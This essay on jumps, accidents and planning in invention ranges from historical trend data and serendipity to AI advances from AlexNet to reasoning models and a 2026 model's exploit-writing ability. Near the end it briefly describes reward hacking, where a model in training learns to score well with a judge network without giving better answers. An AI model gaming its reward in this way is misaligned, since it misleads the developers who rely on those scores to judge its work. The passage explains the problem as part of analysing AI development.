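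Several inventions that changed the world did not produce a robust jump. The number of books in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after the printing press it doubled every 43. Growth sped up greatly, but the figures come from so few dates that a single century's jump would not stand out. Based on dubious data, Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. American cotton production seems to have been growing just as fast before the gin as after it.

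Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of slope, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Widely spaced records may account for part of that overlap. When records are closely spaced, the slope can change sharply without a jump. After the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. But the new records came so close together that none counts as a jump of even ten years when measured against one straight line through all the earlier records.

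### Which metrics jump?

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they match a technology's purpose. A "feature" is something good that is not the main point, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" roughly measures what people want the technology to do, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a large jump | All jumps of 10 years or more |
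|---|---|---|---|
| **Features of products** | 16 | 11 | 73 |
| **Technical features, such as light intensity** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Performance proxies for products** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **All others** | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The gap between 11 out of 16 and none out of 6 is probably not luck, but it rests on fewer independent trends than the table lists. If one scattered 11 large jumps at random over these 22 trends, with at most one per trend, all of them would miss the six performance proxies about once in 160 tries. That calculation assumes the trends are independent, but many overlap. Four of the 38 trends are different ways of measuring tall structures, and two are the tonnage and displacement of the same British warships. Those warships supply 17 of the smaller jumps, all of which disappear if one expects ship sizes to follow a steeper curve.

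There is good reason to expect large jumps in a single feature, because builders can achieve them by sacrificing other features. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. When it hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of about one mile. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. A metric that covered the whole purpose of a ship or a gun would have reflected these sacrifices.

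A metric close to a technology's purpose is therefore a better guide to whether the technology is about to become much more useful, and that metric will probably improve fairly steadily. A jump in one feature is weak evidence of a jump in usefulness. But a single feature may be all that matters to a potential victim, and the 7,000-year jump in explosives was in a feature.

A technology also has many features. If each of ten features has an independent 10 per cent chance of jumping in a given decade, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Someone who searches the records for a jump afterwards will therefore usually find one. For the same reason, the low chance of a jump in any one feature is little reassurance to someone who has to guard against every dangerous feature.

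### A broader sample

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 per cent. Because it looked for trends that seemed discontinuous, this figure is at best an upper bound on the share of ordinary trends with such jumps. The bound is rough, since AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid selecting for sudden progress by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for that reason. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve, or 8 per cent of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

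AI Impacts studied eight of the same technologies, which allows a rough check of the guess. Sempere had called the jumps in seven of them big, and AI Impacts found large robust jumps in three of those seven. If the same share of all twelve of Sempere's big jumps met AI Impacts' standard, the figure would be about 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. With only seven cases, the true share could easily be half or double that.

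The two projects counted slightly different things. Sempere's entries include whole fields, such as aviation, and any of the many metrics in a field may jump, so 10 per cent is too high a rate for a single metric. But AI Impacts' test excludes some jumps that probably happened but were poorly recorded, and Sempere thinks the fall in book prices after the printing press is one of them. Sempere's judgements are also those of one person with an interest in finding jumps. A reasonable starting estimate is that about one technology in ten jumps at some point in its history. For those that do, Sempere put the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year.

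Sempere raised the estimate for AI from 10 per cent to about 30 per cent, using judgement rather than calculation, and added that such rates might hold only while people do the research.

### What kinds of accident are there?

Accidents are harder to count than jumps because one has to know what the discoverer was looking for. Yaqub, whose work supplied the Goodyear and saccharin cases, gathered 118 examples of serendipity from Merton's archive, dropped eight, and sorted the other 110 into four types. Each type is named after someone who wrote about discovery.

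| Type | What the researchers were doing | What they found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mertonian** | Working on a definite problem | Its solution, by an unexpected route | Lithium for mania |
| **Walpolian** | Working on a definite problem | The solution to a different one | Cancer drugs from mustard gas |
| **Bushian** | Exploring, or not doing research at all | The solution to an existing problem | Laughing gas as an anaesthetic |
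| **Stephanian** | Exploring, or not doing research at all | Something that solved a later problem | Safety glass |

In 1948 John Cade suspected that the body's handling of uric acid caused mania, and injected the acid as a lithium salt. The treatment worked because of the lithium rather than the uric acid. Cade had been trying to treat mania, so his discovery, like Goodyear's, was not an accident. The other three types are accidents. In 1943 investigators trying to establish whether a mustard gas explosion was an enemy attack noticed that the exposed soldiers were losing white blood cells. This suggested a treatment for cancers in which the body makes too many of these cells.

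In 1903 the French chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken pieces stayed together, held by a film left inside by an evaporated solution. He had a use for it only later, when he heard about car passengers cut by flying glass. According to Pievani's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, he had put the flask away in a cupboard until the growth of the car market created the problem.

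Yaqub also describes four things that help turn an accident into a discovery: theory, observation, error and contacts. Theory matters because nobody can be surprised without an expectation. Judah Folkman had already proposed that tumours need new blood vessels to grow, so his team had a reason to take an interest when a stray fungus stopped blood-vessel cells from growing in a dish. Observation matters because people differ in what they notice. Many scientists had operated on African frogs whose skin contains an antimicrobial substance, but only Michael Zasloff noticed it.

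Errors can push an experiment outside its usual limits. Barry Marshall's laboratory threw away its cultures of stomach bacteria if nothing had grown after 48 hours. One Easter the staff left some plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria appeared. Personal contacts then bring a finding to someone who can use it. Folkman's group found a second, better substance through a chance meeting at a conference.

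Yaqub's examples cannot show how common any type is. They come from stories that people sent to Merton or that Merton clipped from magazines, and Yaqub required only that a story be plausible. Merton wrote reminders in the margins to check whether the stories were true, but in most cases he never found out.

### How many of the stories are true?

Dattani doubts many stories of accidental discovery. In the usual story of the chicken cholera vaccine, Louis Pasteur ran out of fresh broth, used a stale one and found that it protected the birds. Pasteur told his family to keep his notebooks private, but after a grandson released them, historians found that his assistant Émile Roux had done the key experiments on purpose while Pasteur was away. Between them, the two men carried out hundreds of experiments to find reliable ways to make vaccines. The story that Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when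 a screen happened to glow in a dark room is only a hypothesis, because he had his notes burned after his death.

Dattani adds newer cases from the writer Niko McCarty, who looked into several biology discoveries reputed to be lucky. Green fluorescent protein, which lets biologists see where a protein is inside a cell, came from systematic trial and error. So did nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA as it passes through a tiny hole. The inventors of optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light, wrote down exactly what they needed and then listed every way they could imagine to get it. McCarty calls this "engineered serendipity".

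Röntgen and Pasteur both appear in Yaqub's collection, so the doubts about their stories weaken it a little. The case against Pasteur's story is stronger because his notebooks contradict it. Röntgen's notebooks were lost, so the popular story about him is unproved but may still be true. Dattani also selected well-known stories to question, and the people who admired such stories had been selective too, so the essay does not show what share of discoveries were accidents.

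Dattani accepts Hare's account of penicillin and agrees that some drugs, like sildenafil, turn out to treat a different condition. Doctors gave colchicine for gout for centuries before anyone found that it helps against heart disease. Dattani mainly rejects the idea that luck was responsible for these advances, since somebody still had to see how the accident could be useful and spend years working on it.

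Two larger studies do not rely on anecdotes. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) compares more than 90,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, with the 1.2 million publications they led to. A program sorted the grants and publications into categories by disease and field. Seventy per cent of the publications fell into at least one category outside their grant's, and on average 40 per cent of a publication's categories were unexpected in this way. So medical researchers often end up working in areas their grants did not describe. This does not mean that 70 per cent of their results were accidents. A researcher may plan to study a second disease without mentioning it in the application, the program may misclassify a text, and most publications contain nothing that anyone would call a discovery.

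*Predictable serendipity* covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won a Nobel Prize. It attributes those known as serendipitous to the first use of a powerful new tool. A better microscope revealed cells, and an electrical discharge tube revealed X-rays. If that is right, one can sometimes predict when and where accidental discoveries will happen without knowing what they will be. But the sample contains only successes. Measuring how well new tools predict such discoveries would also require counting the tools that revealed nothing surprising.

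### How long do inventions wait?

If invention depended heavily on lucky accidents, many inventions should have appeared long after they became possible. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked for such delays in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026). With help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, he tried to estimate when each of 190 inventions became straightforward to invent, and compared that date with when it was actually invented. For 90 per cent of the 166 inventions he could date, the gap was no more than 50 years. Delays were longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones.

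Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the aeroplane as a typical case of delay. No engine was powerful enough for its weight until about 1880, so powered flight was hardly feasible before the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The longest delays include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Anaesthesia fits the idea that some discoveries come only after a lucky observation. People were already taking laughing gas when, in 1844, Horace Wells saw a man who had taken it injure his leg and heard him say he felt no pain.

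Fifty years is not very quick, and the study has other limits. Potter's list contains only things that people eventually invented, so it omits the longest waits, such as an idea that has been feasible since 1700 and still hasn't occurred to anybody. Judging when an invention became "straightforward" also takes hindsight. An AI model that has read how the invention came about may underestimate how hard it was to think of and date that point too early, or it may treat everything the inventor happened to use as necessary and date it too late. Potter published the full instructions and answers, so others can check individual dates. The finding that most major inventions follow within decades of their ingredients becoming available is probably sound, but the exact figure for any one invention is unreliable.

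### Invention as a search

*Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) may help explain why the wait is longest in medicine. It treats every conceivable arrangement of parts, materials and physical effects as a point in an enormous space. Very few points are useful, and an inventor has to find one.

There are too many possible devices to search at random. The economist Matt Clancy found 272 named equations listed on Wikipedia. If each describes a physical regularity that a device either uses or doesn't, there are 2²⁷² combinations, about 8 × 10⁸¹. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰, and it leaves out the many ways to arrange each combination.

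Information shrinks the space of possibilities to search, and the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves it. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, give the example of 50 elements, which allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, over a quadrillion. Testing one a minute would take more than two billion years. If a theory shows that 25 of the elements are irrelevant, testing the remaining 2²⁵ combinations would take 64 years. If it eliminates 15 more, only 1,024 combinations remain, and testing them would take 17 hours.

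Nineteenth-century inventors of flying machines knew from physics and from birds that they needed wings, propulsion and some means of control. Many still built machines that did not fly, because there were so many ways to combine the three. Potter attributes much of the Wright brothers' success to their skill at gathering information, which let them eliminate bad designs faster than their rivals.

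Accumulating small steps can also be a way to find complex designs, but only if the intermediate steps are themselves useful. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) had a program combine simple logic circuits at random and keep the useful ones as parts for later circuits. A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. The outputs of such a circuit could depend on its inputs in (2⁹)^(2¹⁶) different ways, a number with more than 177,000 digits. The program nevertheless produced these adders without much difficulty, because it could build them from simpler circuits it had already kept.

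Researchers disagree about how much thinking the process needs. In *Explaining Technology*, Roger Koppl and colleagues argue that "progress comes from tinkering, not thinkering". Their equation for the number of different goods M in an economy is

M(t) = M(t − 1) + P × Σ αᵢ × C(M(t − 1), i),

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from the existing M, αᵢ is the share of those combinations that people try, P is the chance that a trial succeeds, and the sum runs over combinations of every size. To see what it implies, take only pairs, and suppose that one pair in 100 yields a new good. Ten goods form 45 pairs and give about half a new good in the next period. A hundred goods form 4,950 pairs and give 50, and a thousand give about 5,000. Growth accelerates without anybody becoming cleverer.

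Felin and Singell accept that this can describe the long run but object that it leaves out the hard part, which is how people choose what to combine. In the equation, the share of combinations people try depends only on how many ingredients they have, so it can't explain why the Wright brothers tried wings and engines but never "locomotives, ink pots, and mustard seeds", an example Koppl and colleagues use themselves. Felin and Singell conclude that inventors must have a theory, possibly a wrong one, that makes some combinations stand out.

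The case histories support a position between deliberate breakthrough and unplanned accumulation. With ammonia, theory narrowed the search and testing completed it. Even Cade's mistaken theory led him to inject lithium.

### Where are accidents most likely?

One can think of the number of accidental discoveries in a field as a product:

trials × share with a surprising result × share of surprises that are useful × share of useful surprises that somebody notices.

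Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers run 100,000 trials and 5 per cent of the results surprise them. If 1 in 1,000 of those surprises is useful and the researchers notice a fifth of the useful ones, the expected number of discoveries is one. If a better theory reduces the share of surprises to 0.5 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.1.

Theory also increases the last factor, as it did for Folkman, since people with no expectations don't notice when something violates them. Accidents should therefore be most frequent where researchers know enough to have expectations but not enough to make them reliable. This fits medicine, with its unpredictable side effects and closely watched patients, and chemistry, with its unintended products. Designers of electronic circuits, by contrast, can usually calculate what a circuit will do, although Bardeen and Brattain were wrong about how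 their own amplifier worked.

The same reasoning may explain Potter's waiting times. People soon find what has become possible when theory is a good guide, but otherwise it takes a long search or a lucky observation. The studies here don't include counts of accidents by field, though, so this is an inference from a plausible mechanism and a few cases. Medical advances may also have taken longer for other reasons, such as the danger of experimenting on patients.

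It is less clear why some fields jump more than others. Grace points out that the data don't fit very well with the idea that the simplest quantities should jump most because they have fewer parts over which ups and downs can average out. The eight technical trends averaged one jump each, and the product features averaged 4.6. What people choose to build seems to matter at least as much as the number of parts.

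### Would someone else have found it?

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. Coincidences like this suggest that inventions come when conditions allow them, whoever makes them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter checked about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found that for 105 (55 per cent), more than one person had worked seriously on the idea or at least described a mechanism that might have worked. For 72 (38 per cent), more than one had succeeded or come close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

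The rates varied little between fields or over time. They depend on Potter's judgement of who worked independently, and independence is often hard to establish. For instance, he excluded Thomas Hancock, who developed his own way of treating rubber only after examining a sample of Goodyear's.

Other counts of independent discovery are much lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies in which about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific papers reported a discovery that someone else had made independently. He estimates that inventors reinvent at most 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

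Separating important ideas from ordinary ones resolves most of the disagreement. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, while most papers and patents change very little. Researchers also concentrate on problems that look important. Biologists who work out protein structures made almost 50 times as many submissions on the most popular group of related proteins as on the typical one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance each year of a second discoverer, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years drops to 12 per cent.

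Clancy concludes that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody can see beforehand. Accidental discoveries are often among these. Nobody was looking for glass that broke without scattering when Benedictus dropped his flask, whereas many people in the 1870s were looking for a better lamp. Potter's data are somewhat reassuring because his list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, and the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate those inventions from the rest.

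Pievani objects to the idea that discoveries are "in the air". Nobody can rerun history without Darwin or Benedictus, and once people know the outcome, a string of coincidences starts to seem inevitable. This objection is fair against anyone who reasons from a single famous pair of inventors. It is weaker against a count of 190 important inventions, 72 of which had a second inventor at or near success. If important inventions depended on rare individuals, those 72 should not have had one. Pievani also suspects that the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be lucky, since newcomers are less attached to established ideas, but offers no count to support this.

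Even when an invention is close to inevitable, its date may depend on one person. After the Atlantic cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to get another one working, mostly because the project lacked support. Cyrus Field led all five attempts, invested a lot of his own money and kept forming new companies when others had lost interest. Grace thinks he may have made fast transatlantic communication available years earlier.

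## Which AI advances were planned?

Cyrus Field knew what his telegraph cable would do if it worked. The main AI advances since 2012 also came from attempts to improve something specific, but some of the resulting systems turned out to have other abilities that mattered more.

### AlexNet and the transformer

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

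Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wanted better image recognition, and they achieved it mostly with parts that already existed. The basic design of their network, AlexNet, dated from the 1980s. They made it much larger, trained it on 1.2 million images, added some newer training methods, and ran it on two graphics processors designed for video games. They also correctly predicted that their results would improve with faster processors and bigger collections of images.

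The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from eight Google researchers who were working on translation. The best translation programs then read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) described a network that compares all the words in a sentence with one another at once, which lets many processors share the work. The network translated English into German better than any earlier system and took much less computing to train.

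"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer mainly for translation and described plans to try it on images, audio and video. The paper did not predict that a transformer trained on enough text would answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. So the transformer was a deliberate breakthrough in translation, but it became famous for a use that its makers had at most partly foreseen.

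### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI used the transformer to predict the next fragment of text. In 2020 it described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. If a user put a few solved examples of a task, such as translation, arithmetic or unscrambling words, in the prompt (the text that the model has to continue), GPT-3 could often solve the next case without any change to its adjustable numbers.

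OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 separately for these tasks, but its researchers were not surprised that it could do them. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of this ability the year before, though no one had designed it to. Tom Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that they expected the ability to grow with the size of the model, and they deliberately followed it up by building eight models of different sizes to test this.

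It is less clear what the examples do. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from them, because it can already do the task and the examples only show which task the user wants. They tested this on translation from French. On a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a prompt with no examples, just the names of the two languages and a colon after each, scored 33.3 for closeness to human translations, while ten examples in OpenAI's format scored 27.9. On a smaller version, the ten examples did slightly better, 25.1 to 23.5, and Reynolds and McDonell tested only this one task in detail. Still, their results showed that OpenAI's own tests had underestimated what GPT-3 could do without examples.

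### Who discovered step-by-step reasoning?

It is largely true that players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model could solve harder problems if it wrote out its reasoning. Researchers were involved both earlier and later than in the popular version of the story, in which they caught up with the players in 2022.

GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. Players of the game AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found that they could get correct answers by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates this discovery to July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper, and says that nobody had predicted it.

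A forum post from that year, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (Robertson, 2020), supports the account. Robertson used *AI Dungeon* to lead GPT-3 through adding up a list of numbers, with one copy of the model picking out the first number and another keeping the running total. Robertson called the idea "un-original", so the post does not establish who had it first. It also shows how much the results depended on the person writing the prompt. Robertson had to work around GPT-3's mistakes, and a reader who tried a similar prompt got a useless answer.

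Reynolds and McDonell wrote up the method in February 2021, a year before the date in the popular story. They credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid. To try to do without the human guide, they began GPT-3's answer with a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and let it continue. In one printed example, they asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 split the problem up sensibly but answered 27 instead of 81. At that stage the only evidence was demonstrations, and nobody had measured how often the method worked.

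The idea of having a model write out intermediate steps was older than GPT-3. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2017 in which researchers trained a model to do this. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds that Maxwell Nye and colleagues had already tried "scratchpads" for intermediate calculations. The players found that a model already on the market would write out its steps without further training.

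Wei and colleagues at Google measured the effect of putting eight worked solutions in the prompt. The largest models then solved more than twice as many school word problems. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than if they had answered directly. To find out why the method worked, the group replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which gives the model extra computation but no content. That did not help, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer.

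Gwern explains why steps matter with the same arithmetic that accounts for the poor yield of early chips, where every component had to work. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 per cent of the time solves the whole problem only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Writing the steps out turns one hard problem into several easy ones, and a modest gain on each makes a correct final answer much more likely.

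OpenAI did not plan GPT-3's capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning, and it released the model without knowing how to elicit it. Some of the users who discovered it were playing a game and found it purely by accident, but others were trying to get the model to do arithmetic. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that the paper by Wei and colleagues came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and draws the worrying conclusion that for all that time the public had a model that was more capable than people thought. The July 2020 posts shorten the gap to about two months, but only for people who were reading the forums where they appeared.

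### Training models to reason

Developers then made the users' trick a training goal. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when it was stuck.

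Three of the researchers described their goals in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. Brown had built poker programs and knew that game-playing programs did far better with time to think, and he wanted the same for language models. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve language models' mathematics and had helped build several special-purpose systems for it. A model trained with the new method outperformed all of those systems. When the team read its reasoning, they saw that it identified errors in its work and backtracked.

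The team had wanted this behaviour, which they called backtracking, and had discussed how to produce it. But Lightman had doubted that a model that writes text one fragment at a time would ever do it. Brown said that OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work, although the path was never clear and much of the research failed. OpenAI's research resembles Bednorz and Müller's search for a superconductor more than Haber's work on ammonia, because nobody could calculate beforehand that what the researchers wanted was possible.

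OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so readers can distinguish what its researchers designed from what they merely observed. The researchers wanted to avoid collecting human-written reasoning because it was expensive and because they suspected that copying human habits would keep a model from finding better ones. So they applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had gone through only initial training, and called the result R1-Zero.

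For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave every answer a reward r for being correct, which it could check automatically in mathematics and coding, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right places. It then compared each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (r − average r of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, and a correct answer earns one extra point. The extra points average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the four correct answers more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. The method therefore needs a model that already gets some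 answers right.

The researchers designed the rewards, the format and an instruction to reason before answering, but they did not tell the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's line of thought, gives 71.0 per cent, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.) The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly during training.

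At step 8,200, the score and the length of the answers both jumped because the researchers had just doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

DeepSeek's researchers may go too far in describing the new habits as the model's own development. The model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably included many people correcting themselves halfway through a calculation. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes occasionally, so it may have made an existing habit common rather than created a new one. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's view that GPT-3 could already work through a problem in many ways.

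Some of the traits that appeared in R1-Zero were unwanted. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the researchers added some human-style examples and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

### Hacking and mathematics in 2026

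On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control, for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. It produced 181 that worked, while Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. Outside the company, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* calls the model a major advance in writing exploits, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it a step up in a field already moving fast.

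Anthropic's researchers say they "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, disagrees. He thinks the likely cause is reinforcement learning aimed at such skills, using tasks that a program can check, and that the model's larger size and initial training mattered less. Such reinforcement learning would be feasible. Carlini and colleagues note that the kind of flaw they focused on is easy to verify because a standard tool detects it reliably, and a developer could use such a tool to assign rewards.

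But Millidge is inferring the training from the test scores, while Anthropic's researchers are in a position to know what the training was. Their statement is the better evidence, even though outsiders can't check it and a company may prefer not to say that it trained a model to hack. Because it says "explicitly", however, the statement doesn't rule out a great deal of practice at related tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs, and finding bugs is part of an attacker's work. If the model did get that practice, its hacking ability resembles sildenafil's effect, in that Anthropic got the general improvement it wanted and one of the most important uses of that improvement was in a different area.

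Anthropic was at least testing for this ability, regularly running its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grading the worst crash they could cause. Yet a month before the announcement, its researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Mathematics is a clearer case of an ability that laboratories wanted. Alexander Wei, a member of OpenAI's MathGen team, told Scientific American that a few months before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team decided to make a "mad dash" to prepare a model for it. Lightman's work on o1 had the same aim. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem at the first attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that it was a "general-purpose reasoning model", which means that OpenAI had not built it for mathematics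 alone. Its mathematical ability was not necessarily a by-product, though, since developers had used mathematics to train and test such models from the start.

### Was the accumulation itself the plan?

| Advance | What the developers chose | What resulted | Had they aimed at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | A larger network, more images | Better image recognition | Yes |
| **Transformer** | A faster way to process sentences | Better translation, later general language models | Only the translation |
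| **GPT-3** | A model 100 times larger | Tasks picked up from examples | They expected it but did not train for it separately |
| **Step-by-step prompts** | Nothing, since users found them | Better arithmetic | Not at OpenAI |
| **o1 and R1-Zero** | Rewards for good answers | Better mathematics, self-correction, mixed languages (R1-Zero) | The mathematics, and at OpenAI the self-correction |
| **Mythos Preview** | General training in code and reasoning | Working exploits | No, according to Anthropic |

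One can read this history as the success of a plan. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that for 70 years, general methods that could use more computing power had ended up beating methods built on human expertise. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues put numbers on this for language models. They found that prediction error falls roughly as

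error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05),

so ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much by about 29 per cent. When OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 that May, they cited this result as a reason to expect gains from a larger model. In October a second paper found similar curves for images, video and mathematics. By 2026, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers had announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the belief that computing power would go on mattering. Nobody spends that much by accident. The chip industry did something similar when it turned Moore's few data points into a schedule.

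But the plan was less certain than it can look in hindsight. Brown says that for some time most researchers in his field overlooked the approach behind GPT, and that OpenAI was the exception. Even at OpenAI, people backed different ideas. Akkaya joined to work on robotics, which she then thought was the way to general AI. A laboratory that tries several approaches and succeeds with one did intend the result, but it did not know beforehand that the approach would work.

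On the other reading, laboratories plan only what goes into a model. OpenAI could use Kaplan's curve to estimate how well GPT-3 would predict text, but not to foresee that it would multiply correctly when prompted to write as a character explaining the arithmetic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists this unpredictability among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because abilities often arrive sooner than experts expect and safety measures lag behind.

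Reasoning models are the best evidence against this reading. OpenAI spent years looking for a way to make models better at mathematics and at correcting their own mistakes, and it achieved both. Developers now choose tasks and rewards to train particular skills, so they have more control over what models learn than they had in 2020. If Millidge is right about Mythos Preview, even its hacking ability was closer to a planned result.

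The two readings are mostly about different things. Developers deliberately increased computing, data and model size, with the broad aim of making models more capable. The particular abilities range from fully intended (image recognition) to unsuspected (step-by-step arithmetic). Most of the important ones lie in between, where developers wanted progress in a general direction and found out afterwards what their models could do. The plan is therefore a much better guide to whether next year's model will be better than to whether it will be able to break into a hospital's computers.

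### Is it like screening for drugs?

Developing an AI model resembles Mittasch's search for a catalyst or a drug company's search for a medicine. In each case people set up a test, try many possibilities and keep what scores well, often without knowing why it works. The quality of the test therefore matters. Scannell and Bosley showed that a drug screen is only as good as its correlation with what happens in patients. DeepSeek's researchers had the same problem when they used a second neural network to judge answers. With enough training, a model learns to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers, which AI researchers call reward hacking. They avoided such judges for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They had no such check for general helpfulness, so they used the judge for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

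The comparison fails because AI developers have to think of tests for a model's abilities after they have built it. Mittasch's team measured ammonia, so it could hardly miss a catalyst that made a lot of it. An AI developer rewards correct predictions or correct answers and gets a single model with thousands of abilities, most of which nobody has listed. The developer can overlook an ability that nobody thought to test or that appears only with the right prompt. In this respect, GPT-3 in 2020 was more like sulphanilamide, which dye makers produced for decades before anyone knew that it cured infections.

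Training is also more cumulative than screening. Each training step starts from the network the previous step produced, whereas a chemist who discards one substance usually starts afresh with the next. The work on penicillin in Peoria and afterwards is a closer match to training, since researchers repeatedly altered the most productive mould they had and kept the best of its descendants.

Finally, an AI developer can use smaller models to estimate a larger model's average prediction error before paying to train it. Mittasch had a good idea of what he was looking for but no similar way to forecast his results. After 5,000 tests, he could not have said how much better the catalyst would be after 20,000.

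## Has AI capability followed its trends?

A model's prediction error is easier to forecast than its abilities, but ability has also been measured over time. One broad measure of ability has risen almost linearly since 2024, while scores on a single hard test rose from near zero to almost full marks in 14 months.

### What a scaling law predicts

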